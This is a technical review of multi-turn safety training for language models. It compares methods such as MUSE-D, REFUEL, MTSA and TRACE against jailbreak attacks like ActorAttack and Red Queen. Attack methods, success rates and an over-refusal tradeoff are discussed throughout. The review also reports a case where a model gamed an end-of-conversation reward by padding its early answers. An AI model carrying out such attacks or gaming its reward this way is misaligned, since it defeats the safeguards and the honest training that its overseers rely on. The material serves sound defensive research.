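The harmful requests came from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and Llama-3-8B generated the replies in the conversations. The researchers used the resulting pairs to tune Llama-3-8B, the larger Llama-3-70B, and Qwen2.5-7B, which comes from a different developer. The last two were therefore trained on another model's replies.

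### What MUSE-D added to ordinary DPO

The tests used requests from HarmBench, a separate benchmark, and three attacks that gradually steer a conversation. MUSE-A had also generated the training conversations, while CoA and ActorAttack were held out of training. The last column is again based on an assumed 200 conversations per score.

| Model | Attack | Untuned | DPO | MUSE-D | Fewer failures than DPO |
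|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | CoA | 11.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B | MUSE-A | 36.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 4 |
| Llama-3-70B | CoA | 11.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1 |
| Llama-3-70B | ActorAttack | 13.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 1 |
| Llama-3-70B | MUSE-A | 44.5% | 7.0% | 5.5% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CoA | 39.0% | 20.0% | 16.5% | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ActorAttack | 57.0% | 38.5% | 14.5% | 48 |
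| Qwen2.5-7B | MUSE-A | 78.5% | 54.5% | 47.5% | 14 |

Ordinary DPO accounts for most of the improvement. On Llama-3-8B under MUSE-A, it prevented 65 of the 72 failures, and MUSE-D prevented four more.

Differences of that size could easily be chance. Under MUSE-A, Llama-3-8B failed seven times when tuned with DPO and three times when tuned with MUSE-D. Ten coin tosses split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. Even the gap of 14 conversations in the last row could be chance, because it amounts to 7 points with a standard error of about 5.

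Only one difference is clearly too large to be explained by sampling error. Under ActorAttack, Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate was 38.5% after DPO and 14.5% after MUSE-D, a gap of more than five standard errors. ActorAttack was also held out from training, so the lower rate doesn't just reflect what the model learned about MUSE-A.

MUSE-D did better in all nine rows, which is some evidence of a small general advantage. But the rows aren't independent. The three scores for each model come from the same tuned copy, so a lucky training run would improve all three. The paper repeats some of its attack experiments five times, but not the tuning.

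A bigger problem is that the paper calls its DPO baseline standard DPO without specifying which pairs it trained on, or how many. The baseline may have used only the endings of the same conversations, in which case the experiment compares training on the last turn with training on the last turn plus earlier ones. The paper criticizes existing methods for treating a whole dialogue as a single training example, which suggests this reading. But the baseline could also have used single-turn pairs from BeaverTails. In that case, single-turn tuning cut Llama-3-8B's ASR on a multi-turn attack from 36% to 3.5%, leaving little room for the histories to reduce it further.

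### Isolated prompts and ordinary chat

The researchers also tested MUSE-D on four single-turn attacks, although its training data contained none. The table gives the ASR before and after tuning.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (automatic rewording) | 9.5 → 0.0 | 22.0 → 0.0 | 19.0 → 2.0 |
| CipherChat (enciphered text) | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 68.5 → 43.0 |
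| CodeAttack (requests as code) | 27.5 → 26.0 | 59.0 → 48.5 | 35.5 → 31.5 |
| MultiLingual (translation) | 80.0 → 42.5 | 63.5 → 41.0 | 75.0 → 75.5 |

The table doesn't support the paper's claim that MUSE-D substantially reduces ASR under all of these attacks. The improvement is close to complete for reworded requests but much smaller for requests written as code, and Qwen2.5-7B didn't improve at all on translated ones. This makes sense if the model mostly learned to recognise harmful aims in ordinary prose, which is how the attacker wrote in the training conversations. The table has no DPO column, so we can't tell whether the earlier turns contributed to the transfer.

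After MUSE-D, scores on mathematics, general knowledge and science questions changed little, but conversation scores fell. The largest drop on the question tests was 2 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, where DPO had the same score. On MT-Bench, a multi-turn chat test marked out of ten by GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B fell from 7.14 to 6.96 with DPO and to 6.71 with MUSE-D. The larger Llama stayed at 7.98 with DPO and fell to 7.94 with MUSE-D. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 7.96 to 7.99 with DPO but fell to 7.83 with MUSE-D.

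The drops are small, but MUSE-D had the lowest score on all three models, and MT-Bench is the only one of the four capability tests that involves conversation. Training a model to respond cautiously to early, innocent-looking messages could plausibly make it a little worse at ordinary chat. A test on harmless conversations that resemble the attacks would show whether this caused the drops, but the evaluation doesn't include one.

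### Training the last turn with and without earlier ones

A later experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of earlier turns. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) took conversations that had ended in a harmful reply, deleted one earlier exchange, kept the last user message, and had the model answer again. If the new answer was safe, they counted the deleted exchange as critical. By this measure, 47% of the earlier exchanges were critical.

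This is a better test of cause than MUSE-D's risk ratio, because it changes one thing and measures the result. It's still noisy. A model given the same message twice may refuse only once, so some exchanges will look critical by chance.

He et al. built preference data from both the critical earlier turns and the final harmful ones, using a different kind of rewrite for each. They then tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on all of the data and another without the earlier turns. Their method, TRACE, is unrelated to the TRACE of Li et al. For comparison, they included MUSE-D and SafeMT, an older multi-turn safety dataset.

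The table gives the ASR under three multi-turn attacks and on plain harmful requests, followed by accuracy on GSM8K math problems. All figures are percentages.

| Training | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | He and colleagues' attack | Plain requests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 51.6 | 87.8 | 3.9 | 86.5 |
| SafeMT | 3.1 | 9.4 | 28.3 | 9.0 | 81.0 |
| MUSE-D | 30.8 | 6.3 | 50.9 | 0.2 | 82.5 |
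| Final turns only | 17.6 | 1.3 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 83.5 |
| Final and earlier turns | 15.7 | 1.9 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 84.5 |

He and colleagues attribute a further reduction in attack success rate (ASR) to the earlier turns. The multi-turn scores are consistent with a test of 159 requests, which implies that the model trained only on final turns failed 28, 2 and 16 times under the three attacks. The model trained with the earlier turns as well failed 25, 3 and 15 times. The total fell from 46 to 43 failures in 477 conversations, which is no evidence of a difference. The model trained with earlier turns also had extra training data, which would normally give it an advantage.

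Including the earlier turns may have helped preserve the model's ability. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was 34.2% before tuning, 32.0% after tuning without the earlier turns, and 35.6% after tuning with them. But GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so the gap between the two tuned versions could also be due to chance.

The earlier turns might add so little because the history already contains everything that made the conversation risky by the time the model reaches the last message. If the model has learned to refuse at that point, it doesn't need to have avoided the earlier exchanges, at least when they are harmless in themselves. Toxic output could be different, because an insult in the second turn has already done harm by the fifth. But that insult is itself a harmful reply, so a developer could make an ordinary preference pair from it without estimating risk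 ratios.

The experiment also complicates the results for MUSE-D. In the original paper, MUSE-D protected Qwen2.5-7B well against ActorAttack, which succeeded 14.5% of the time, but MUSE-A still succeeded 47.5% of the time. He and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with 30.8% for ActorAttack and 6.3% for MUSE-A. They also report two different scores for the untuned model under ActorAttack, 47.2% in this comparison and 34.6% in another. Measured against the lower score, MUSE-D would have reduced ActorAttack's success rate by only 3.8 percentage points. The two papers used different judges and probably different versions of the attacks, so neither result refutes the other, but MUSE-D's one large advantage over DPO now looks less certain.

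SafeMT's row shows why a safety evaluation should include isolated prompts. Its data came from the researchers who developed ActorAttack, and SafeMT was the best defence against that attack. But the tuned model complied with 9.0% of plain harmful requests, up from 3.9%. Multi-turn data doesn't always have this effect, since MUSE-D and both of He and colleagues' versions made the model safer on plain requests.

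Training on earlier turns also changes the amount of computation needed. Guo and colleagues compared training only on the last round with their method, which trains on risky turns and plays each conversation out to the end. Their method used fewer training tokens (1,176 against 1,792), probably because pairs from earlier turns have shorter histories, but it also generated 982 tokens of new conversation. They report a 17% increase in total tokens, but they divided by the new total instead of the old one, and the correct figure is 20%. Generating text usually takes less computation than training on it, so the real difference may be smaller.

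### The same requests with and without their histories

None of these experiments compares pairs that include the conversation with otherwise identical pairs that don't, and no text-only safety study seems to have made that comparison. For models that also read images, *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) asks the closely related question of whether safe behaviour learned from single-turn data breaks down as a conversation gets longer.

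The closest evidence is still the chat-quality experiment in *TurnWise*, in which cutting the added conversations to one message preserved nearly all of the gain against GPT-4 under DPO. The histories mattered more when the paper repeated the experiment with supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rejected replies. The score in conversation against GPT-4 rose from 10.0 to 16.9 with single messages and to 20.7 with full conversations, so the histories account for 3.8 of the 10.7 points gained. One possible reason is that the fine-tuned model started from a much lower score than the DPO runs, which started from 37.4, and had more to learn about conversation.

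Fine-tuning on full conversations also lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 81.3 to 72.8, while DPO on similar conversations barely changed it. That is a reason to choose preference pairs for this kind of data, even if the conversation histories themselves contribute less.

Researchers could run the safety version with existing data. The final pairs in MUSE-D end with a plainly worded harmful request, so deleting the history would leave a sensible single-turn pair with the same two replies. But the untuned Llama-3-8B complied with only 3% of such requests when they were sent without earlier turns. The single-turn arm would mostly train the model to refuse requests it already refuses, and would probably do worse than the multi-turn arm for that reason.

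The Red Queen dataset would allow a fairer comparison, because it contains each story both as a single message and as a conversation, with the same harmful actions. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the single messages and another on the conversations, using the same preferred replies, and then test both copies on both formats. This would show whether single-turn pairs with concealed aims are enough.

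## Rewarding a reply by how the conversation ends

A preference pair usually records which of two replies looked better at the time. A developer can instead let the conversation continue from each reply and reward the one that led to the better ending. Gao and colleagues tried this on general chat and found a modest benefit. Guo and colleagues built it into MTSA, which made two models much safer under multi-turn attacks. A later comparison on identical data found no advantage over ordinary DPO on one model, and a gain on another that came with many more refusals of harmless requests.

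### Credit for later harm

A reply can cause harm later because it becomes part of the conversation history. Li and colleagues point out that multi-turn attacks exploit a history the model helps build. A model that goes along with a user's cover story in its second reply has not yet done harm, but a refusal two turns later would be inconsistent with what it has already written. The question about the nickname can cause harm in the same way.

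To solve the credit assignment problem, we need to know how the conversation would have gone if the chatbot had replied differently at a given turn. This is hard to learn with people but easy with language models, because a developer can return to any turn and have the model answer again. If conversations are identical up to one reply, any average difference in how they end comes from that reply. MUSE-D's risk ratio doesn't include this comparison.

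### Comparing two endings

Gao and colleagues call their method REFUEL. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The current model has a conversation with a user, or with another model that plays the user.
2. The developer picks one turn at random, goes back to it and has the model write a second reply to the same history.
3. The conversation continues from the second reply until it is as long as the original.
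4. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
5. Training adjusts the probabilities of the two replies at the chosen turn to match the gap between the scores.

Let $y$ and $y'$ be the two replies to the history $h$, $C$ and $C'$ the complete conversations, and $\pi_t$ the policy at the start of the round. The loss on the pair is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid h)}{\pi_t(y\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid h)}{\pi_t(y'\mid h)}\right]-\big[R(C)-R(C')\big]\right)^2$$

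The first square bracket contains the same difference in log-ratios as the DPO loss, with $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$. Suppose $1/\eta$ is 0.1, as in the second round of Gao and colleagues' main experiment, and the two conversations score 0.9 and 0.2. The reward gap is 0.7, so the loss is zero when the difference in log-ratios is 7.

At that point, the odds of the better reply against the worse one have risen about 1,100-fold. For replies of 350 tokens, this requires each reply's log-probability to change by only about 0.01 per token.

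| Difference in log-ratios | REFUEL loss | DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 1.69 | 0.13 |

DPO uses only the fact that the first conversation ended better, so its loss keeps falling as the difference grows. REFUEL's loss rises again once the difference passes 7, because a larger difference would overstate how much better the ending was.

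One ending is weak evidence about a reply, since the same reply can lead to many different conversations. Suppose again that an insult follows in 12% of conversations after the question about the nickname and in 4% after an expression of sympathy. A conversation with an insult scores −1 and any other scores 0. If the developer continues the conversation once from each reply, the question leads to the worse ending in 11.5% of pairs and the better ending in 3.5%, and the other 85% are ties.

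The average gap is −0.08. A squared loss is smallest when the prediction equals the average, so over many pairs, training with REFUEL would push the difference in log-ratios toward −0.8. This would cut the odds of asking the question, relative to offering sympathy, by about 55%.

DPO does not use the ties. The sympathetic reply wins 77% of the other pairs, so with $\beta = 0.1$ DPO's target would be a difference of about 12 in its favour. If both risks were ten times lower, REFUEL's target would shrink from 0.8 to 0.08, while DPO's would still be about 11. Unlike REFUEL, DPO on pairs labeled by how the conversations end could therefore train a model strongly against a reasonable question because of a very rare bad outcome.

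The final reward also has to cover every turn, or an early insult costs nothing.

### What looking ahead added in ordinary chat

Gao and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B in conversations with Llama 3.1 70B, which played the user. GPT-4 compared the tuned model's conversations with the untuned model's. Three of the baselines used the same squared loss as REFUEL but differed in where the conversations came from or which replies they trained. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each version won, averaged over five turns. The bottom right figure is for REFUEL after one round.

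| Source of the conversation history | Last reply only | Reply at any turn, scored by the ending |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| Current model | 54.2 | 56.3 |

The bottom row is the best available test of looking ahead. Both versions trained on fresh conversations of one to five turns, so even the "last reply only" version trained replies at every position. They differ mainly in whether the reward included what happened after the reply. REFUEL was 0.6 points behind at the first turn and 1.6 to 3.8 points ahead at each later turn, which is roughly what we'd expect if it had learned to plan ahead.

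The advantage is small, though, and some of it could be luck. With 500 conversations, each turn's score has a standard error of about 2 points. The two versions also used different values of $\eta$ (1,000 for the baseline and 100 for REFUEL).

The columns are harder to interpret because the fresh conversations, which seem to add two or three points, were also longer. Of the histories from the existing dataset, 54% had only one user message, compared with 20% of the fresh ones.

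In a second experiment, the user's messages came from datasets and didn't depend on the model's replies. On Anthropic's conversations, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons, against 80.2% for last-reply training on fresh histories. On UltraInteract, the dataset from the main experiment, REFUEL won 79.6%, against 73.4%. But when the histories also came from the dataset, training at any turn won only 34.4% on UltraInteract, while training on the last reply alone won 70.4%. Rewarding replies by how the conversation ends can apparently work much worse than last-reply training when the model didn't write the earlier replies.

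Neither experiment measured toxicity. For Anthropic's data, GPT-4 judged only which conversation was more helpful. In one published example, a user wants pranks to play on a "nerd" at school, and both chatbots decline. GPT-4 chose the one that suggested kinder things to do.

Gao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far REFUEL can fall short of some other policy $\pi^*$. Let $D$ be the gap between the average reward of $\pi^*$ and that of a policy REFUEL has produced. After $T$ rounds, at least one of those policies satisfies

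$$D \le c\,H\left(T^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\epsilon\, C_y\, C_s}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant, $H$ the number of turns and $\epsilon$ the average squared error in predicting reward gaps. $C_s$ is the largest factor by which $\pi^*$ reaches any history more often than the training policy does, and $C_y$ is the same for replies. If a good policy would often reach histories that are 100 times rarer in training, the error term is ten times larger. So the bound says little about kinds of conversation that hardly occur in training, and an attack that nobody anticipated leads to exactly such conversations.

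### Training an attacker and a target in turn

MTSA deals with this by generating the attacks during training. One language model, the attacker, plays a user with a harmful aim. The target, which is the model developers want to make safe, answers, and both models improve over three rounds. Guo and colleagues used Zephyr-7B and Llama 2 7B as targets. The attacker started as a copy of Zephyr-7B fine-tuned on synthetic attack conversations.

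The conversations last up to five turns. In the first round, the target is instructed to rewrite its harmful replies to be safe, and the conversation continues from the rewritten reply. In later rounds, the target is safe often enough that sampling several replies is enough. Guo and colleagues pair the highest-reward conversation with the lowest-reward one, update the target on the pair, and update the attacker with DPO.

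MTSA's published loss for the target model is REFUEL's equation in different symbols, with the whole difference squared. However, the argument for REFUEL relies on each ending being a random sample of what the reply leads to. MTSA picks the best and worst of several endings, which makes the gaps larger than between two random ones, so it probably overestimates how much a reply matters. REFUEL's bound doesn't apply to MTSA either, because it assumes that users keep behaving the same way, and MTSA's attacker changes every round.

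The target's reward combines low toxicity with helpfulness, so that refusing everything doesn't earn a high reward. Guo and colleagues scored both with ArmoRM, a reward model that also sets the weight of each aim and that Gao and colleagues had also used. The attacker's reward combines the probability Llama Guard assigns to the reply being unsafe with the variety of the attacks, so that the attacker doesn't keep repeating one that works.

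The extra 20% in tokens over last-turn training apparently doesn't include training the attacker.

### MTSA's results and its two comparators

The table gives results for Zephyr-7B. The first three columns of figures are ASRs in percent, and the last two are chat-quality scores. CoSafe is a multi-turn test of 1,400 questions in which the harmful request refers back to earlier messages. The BeaverTails test has 200 single-turn requests.

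| Training | MTSA's attacker | CoSafe | BeaverTails | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 41.2 | 24.5 | 6.76 | 78.4 |
| HARM, three rounds | 52.5 | 26.8 | 17.5 | 6.35 | 73.9 |
| MART, three rounds | 48.5 | 26.8 | 15.5 | 6.46 | 74.8 |
| MTSA, one round | 42.5 | 27.6 | 16.5 | 6.72 | 78.0 |
| MTSA, two rounds | 30.5 | 21.8 | 14.0 | 6.74 | 78.5 |
| MTSA, three rounds | 23.5 | 18.8 | 11.5 | 6.78 | 77.5 |

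MTSA cut the attack success rate by more than half on all three tests, including the single-turn one, and chat quality hardly changed. Llama 2's rate fell similarly, from 50.5% to 24.0% under MTSA's attacker, from 39.4% to 15.4% on CoSafe and from 21.5% to 10.4% on BeaverTails.

*MART* (2023) also alternately trains an attacker and a target, but only on isolated messages. It uses instruction fine-tuning and rejection sampling, which means generating several answers and keeping the best, and it leaves reinforcement learning and multi-turn conversation to future work. Its results give reason for caution about automated scoring, because after several rounds violations had fallen by 84.7% according to a reward model but by only 53.7% according to human evaluators.

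MART had an attack success rate of 48.5% under MTSA's attacker, 25 points higher than MTSA, which is too large a gap to be chance. The gap on CoSafe was 8 points, also too large to be chance if the test used all 1,400 questions. On BeaverTails, MART failed on 31 of 200 requests and MTSA on 23, a difference that could easily be chance.

This looks like a comparison between single-turn and multi-turn safety training, but the methods differ in much more than that:

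- MTSA trains on conversations, and MART on isolated attacks.
- MTSA uses pairs, so the target also learns which replies to avoid. MART's target only imitates good ones.
- MTSA's reward depends on how the conversation ends, and MART's on the immediate reply.
- MTSA's target practised against earlier versions of the attacker in the first test. MART's target had never met it.
- MTSA trains on harmless prompts in every round. Guo and colleagues don't report how many harmless or harmful examples their MART runs used.

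According to Guo and colleagues, HARM's attacker probes the target over several turns, yet HARM never beat MART by more than a few hundredths of a point on the three tests for Zephyr. Multi-turn attacks alone are therefore unlikely to explain MTSA's lead. But HARM also chooses its attacks differently, from a detailed classification of risks, so comparing it with MTSA doesn't isolate the effect of the future reward.

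Guo and colleagues also tested the tuned Zephyr against two attacks that supplied none of its training conversations.

| Training | ActorAttack (%) | Red Queen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 57.5 |
| MTSA, one round | 24.5 | 31.0 |
| MTSA, two rounds | 17.0 | 24.5 |
| MTSA, three rounds | 12.5 | 19.5 |

This is better evidence than the test with MTSA's own attacker. More than half of the improvement came in the first round. But there are no results for MART, HARM or DPO on these attacks, so we don't know whether MTSA transfers better than simpler training.

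The test requests may not have been new to the model either. All 200 come from AdvBench, a set of 520 requests that also supplied 317 of the 2,073 harmful aims used for training. Guo and colleagues don't mention keeping the test requests out of the training pool. If they drew them at random from the full set, about 120 were also in that pool. The untuned scores in the table match those from the AdvBench test, so the held-out attacks probably used the same requests. CoSafe isn't among the sources of training aims, so it gives the most convincing of the multi-turn results.

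### What the judge counted as toxic

GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how fully it met a request that OpenAI's policies prohibit. Guo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a reply scored 5. A reply that scored 4 therefore counted as a successful defence, even though it contained "explicitly prohibited content" under the judge's instructions.

In one published example of a successful defence, a user wants the tuned model's help with stealing personal data. The model's four replies score 1, 3, 2 and 3. In the last two, it declines to endorse anything illegal but then describes in general terms what criminals do. These replies are much better than full compliance, but they aren't refusals. If tuning turned many 5s into 4s, the fall in ASR would overstate how much safer the model became. Average scores would show this, but the paper gives them only in a graph.

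The graph plots "toxicity" at each of five turns. Its scale runs from 1.5 to above 3, so it must show GPT-4o's scores rather than Llama Guard's probabilities. Guo and colleagues describe the MTSA models as markedly less toxic than the others at every turn. The ASR alone wouldn't show whether the model had become safer throughout or only at the end. However, these scores measure harmful compliance rather than insults.

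The attacker's results raise doubts about whether harm simply accumulates as a conversation gets longer. Over eight turns, the average harm score of the replies it obtained rose from 2.56 to a peak of 3.49 at the third turn, then fell steadily to 2.15. Guo and colleagues attribute the fall to their attacker, which plans for only a few turns. If conversations stop once an attack succeeds, the fall could also come from the easiest targets dropping out.

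### Isolating the future reward

The experiment that comes closest to testing the future reward compares MTSA with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and IPO, a method related to DPO. Guo and colleagues measured how often each tuned model's replies beat the original model's on safety and on helpfulness, and report that MTSA did significantly better than the other methods after three rounds.

The paper doesn't specify whether the other methods also had three rounds of training. If those methods were trained only once, MTSA had two more rounds of new conversations against a stronger attacker. The fair comparison would then be with MTSA after one round, but the paper claims an advantage only after the third. The results are plotted as points on a graph without numbers, so it's also hard to tell how large the advantage was.

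The paper's account of over-refusal is inconsistent. The text puts the increase in wrongly refused requests at 5.62%, but the XSTest score, which is supposed to measure the same thing, falls from 0.283 to 0.231 for Zephyr. The score may count errors on both the 250 safe prompts and the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest. If so, 14 more refusals of safe prompts and 37 fewer cases of compliance with unsafe ones would produce about the reported fall. This is a guess, because the paper describes the score as measuring incorrect refusals.

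### A retest on identical data

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two newer models with several methods on the same data, half attack conversations and half harmless chats. Their version of MTSA rewrites an unsafe reply, continues the conversation from the safe version and uses DPO to fit the difference in future reward. It keeps the original method's use of future reward but not its squared loss. Because every method used the same data, the attacker didn't change as the target was trained.

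The table gives the average percentage of safe outcomes on five multi-turn tests, then the result on one of them, MHJ, which consists of attacks written by people. The last two columns give the percentage of requests wrongly refused on two over-refusal tests.

| Model | Training | Safe, average | Safe, MHJ | XSTest refusals | XSB refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
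| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 69.4 | 46.7 | 10.4 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MTSA | 69.2 | 47.1 | 10.8 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | DPO | 80.2 | 53.6 | 26.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | MTSA | 84.8 | 70.9 | 38.4 | 53.5 |

On Llama, looking ahead made no difference. On Qwen, it added 4.6 points of safety, about three quarters of which came from MHJ. But the model's refusal rate on harmless requests was also 12 to 14 points higher than after DPO, so some of the gain may just come from refusing more often. MUSE-D, whose loss doesn't look ahead, reached 85.7% on the same model with 20.4% refusals on XSTest.

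This suggests that much of MTSA's original advantage came from its fresh attacks and repeated rounds rather than from the future reward. The retest isn't conclusive, because it replaced the squared loss with DPO, which may have removed part of the benefit. A retest with the original loss on the same fixed data would be more conclusive.

Ma and colleagues instead rewarded only the last reply in their own method. They argue that the earlier turns of an attack are mostly harmless, so rewarding every turn would mainly teach the model to handle the easy ones. This is a good objection to scoring each reply separately, but it applies less to REFUEL, which credits an early reply only for its effect on how the conversation ends.

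Their method had the highest average safety on both models, 92.9% on Llama and 93.4% on Qwen in its better versions, so a model can become very safe in conversation without look-ahead. But the method also makes the model write down an assessment of the user's intent and a decision to comply or refuse before each reply, so these results don't show that look-ahead is useless.

Ma and colleagues also found that a model can exploit a reward that comes only at the end of the conversation. When they limited the length of the whole conversation but not of each reply, the model learned to write very long answers to the easy early messages, which left it no tokens to answer the harmful request that came later. They had to cap the length of every reply to prevent this.

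## Making single-turn pairs protect later turns

Unlike the methods discussed so far that aim to make conversations safer, TRACE (Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure), by Li and colleagues, uses no conversations in training. It trains on 400 isolated harmful requests, each with a preferred safe reply and a rejected one. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the average attack success rate (ASR) across seven multi-turn tests from 59.9% to 27.1%, while DPO on the same pairs cut it only to 58.9%. This is the strongest evidence that a developer may not need multi-turn data, but it isn't conclusive, because some of the published scores are clearly errors and none of the methods in the comparison trained on conversations.

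### What equal losses can hide

To prove that a low loss on isolated prompts can't guarantee safe conversations, Li and colleagues compare two policies that give the same probability to every reply in the training data. A preference loss depends only on these probabilities, so both policies have the same loss. If a user opens a conversation with a message longer than any training prompt, that message stays in the history, so the history never matches a training prompt at any turn. The loss therefore doesn't constrain how either policy replies in that conversation. Over $T$ turns, one policy could refuse every time while the other complies every time, a difference of $T$ harmful replies.

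The same argument applies to multi-turn training, because every dataset is finite and a user can always write something longer than anything in it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers any objective trained on finitely many contexts, including their own. The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer preference pairs that include conversation history over single-turn pairs.

A second example shows how a loss can fall because of a single token. Suppose a harmful reply begins with "Sure", and the untuned model begins that way half the time. Training cuts this to 5% and changes nothing else about the reply. The log-ratio for the harmful reply drops to log(0.05/0.5), or −2.3, and the DPO loss falls with it. But if something in a conversation leads the model to write "Sure" anyway, the rest of the harmful reply is as likely as it was before training.

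### When suppression carries over

Li and colleagues then give conditions under which single-turn training does limit the risk in conversation:

$$R \le \left[1-\rho\left(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta}\right)\right]B + L$$

- $R$ is the expected number of harmful replies in a conversation with the tuned model.
- $B$ is the risk budget. At each risky position in those conversations, take the probability that the untuned model would give to a harmful next token, then add these up.
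- $\Delta$ is the amount of suppression. Training must have divided the probability of harmful tokens by at least $e^{\Delta}$ at the matching positions in the training data.
- $\rho$ is the share of $B$ at positions that have such a match, meaning a training request with the same harmful aim.
- $\varepsilon$ is the slack in the match. After tuning, harmful tokens may be up to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times likelier in the conversation than at the matching training position. Before tuning, they may be up to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times less likely.
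- $L$ is leakage, the total rise in harmful probability at positions without a match.

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.8, $\Delta$ is 2, $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and there is no leakage. Then $e^{0.6-2}$ is about 0.25, and the bound is $(1 - 0.8 \times 0.75)B$, or 40% of $B$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the slack cancels the suppression and the bound equals $B$. Even perfect suppression can't bring the bound below 20% of $B$, because training never reached the other fifth of the risk.

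Multi-turn pairs could lower $\varepsilon$ by making the training positions more like those in real conversations. Whether they are worth the extra effort depends on how large $\varepsilon$ is without them. Li and colleagues didn't estimate $\varepsilon$, $\rho$, $L$ or the suppression their training achieved.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful, because $B$ adds up tokens while $R$ counts replies. A 300-token reply with a 1% chance of a harmful token at each position adds 3 to $B$, so five such replies add 15. If the bound is 40% of $B$, it comes to 6 harmful replies in a conversation that contains only five. $B$ also describes the untuned model on conversations that the tuned model reached, so a smaller bound doesn't prove that tuning reduced harm. Experiments are needed to show whether single-turn training protects later turns in the way the theory describes.

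### How TRACE trains on a pair

The preferred replies are refusals with a median length of 14 words, and only 222 of the 400 are distinct. DPO compares the two replies in each pair as a whole. TRACE gives each reply its own loss and treats some tokens as more important than others.

To find the tokens in the safe reply that matter most for refusing, TRACE uses two frozen models. One is the untuned model. The other is a publicly available copy from which someone has removed the internal direction associated with refusals. The score of token $j$ is the difference between its log-probabilities under the two models:

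$$r_j = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{abl}}(y_j)$$

where both probabilities depend on the request and the earlier tokens. Each token then gets partial credit for what follows it:

$$G_j = r_j + \lambda G_{j+1}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.5. Suppose the three words in "I cannot help" score 0.6, 1.0 and 0.1. Working backwards, "help" has a total of 0.1, "cannot" has 1.05 and "I" has about 1.13. "Cannot" has the highest score of its own, but "I" has the highest total because it opens the sentence that leads there. TRACE turns these totals into weights and trains the model to imitate the safe reply, with more emphasis on the tokens that have larger weights. REFUEL and MTSA credit a reply for how the conversation ends, and TRACE applies a similar idea to the words within one reply.

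These scores only make sense when the safe reply is a refusal. A kind answer to the user whose colleagues call her "the whale" isn't a refusal, so both frozen models would probably assign it about the same probability, and the weights would carry little information. To use TRACE against insults, a developer might need a copy of the model with its politeness removed instead.

In the rejected reply, TRACE selects up to ten positions where the current model most favours the rejected token, relative to the untuned model. At each position, it builds a target distribution that gives half the probability to the rejected token and shares the other half among that token and the model's ten most likely tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. Training then pushes the model away from this target. The target includes other likely tokens because lowering the probability of one harmful word may leave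 a harmful synonym in its place.

The update doesn't necessarily suppress the synonyms, though. Suppose the rejected token has a probability of 0.3, two likely alternatives have 0.4 and 0.2, and all other tokens together have 0.1. For simplicity, the target includes only the first three tokens.

| Token | Probability | Share of target | Direction of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected token | 0.30 | 0.67 | −0.37 |
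| First alternative | 0.40 | 0.22 | +0.18 |
| Second alternative | 0.20 | 0.11 | +0.09 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0.00 | +0.10 |

The last column is each token's probability minus its share of the target. It gives the direction and relative size of the change in the token's score before the softmax. The alternatives' scores go up. Li and colleagues themselves show that an alternative's score falls only if the tokens in the target together hold less than half of the probability. A language model's ten most likely tokens usually hold more than half. This part of TRACE may still help, but perhaps not by removing synonyms.

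TRACE also adds a penalty proportional to the length of the gradient, which determines how far an ordinary update would move the model's parameters. The penalty favours parameters around which the loss is flat, in the hope that the model's other abilities will change less. Developers often protect those abilities by also training on harmless examples, which TRACE does not use.

### Results on five models

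Li and colleagues tuned five models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and compared TRACE with seven other methods on the same pairs:

- supervised fine-tuning on the safe replies
- DPO
- B-DPO and Uni-DPO, which reweight the DPO loss
- the method from *X-Boundary* (2025), which acts on the model's internal representations
- DOOR and W-DOOR, from *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025)

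DOOR trains a model to refuse and, separately, to unlearn the harmful reply. W-DOOR adds token weights. Two of the seven tests replay fixed user messages, and the other five adapt their messages to the model's replies. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) across the seven tests, in percent.

| Model | Untuned | DPO | Best of the seven other methods | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
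| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3 | 59.0 | 53.1 (W-DOOR) | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 (DPO) | 27.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4 | 55.0 | 49.9 (W-DOOR) | 27.3 |
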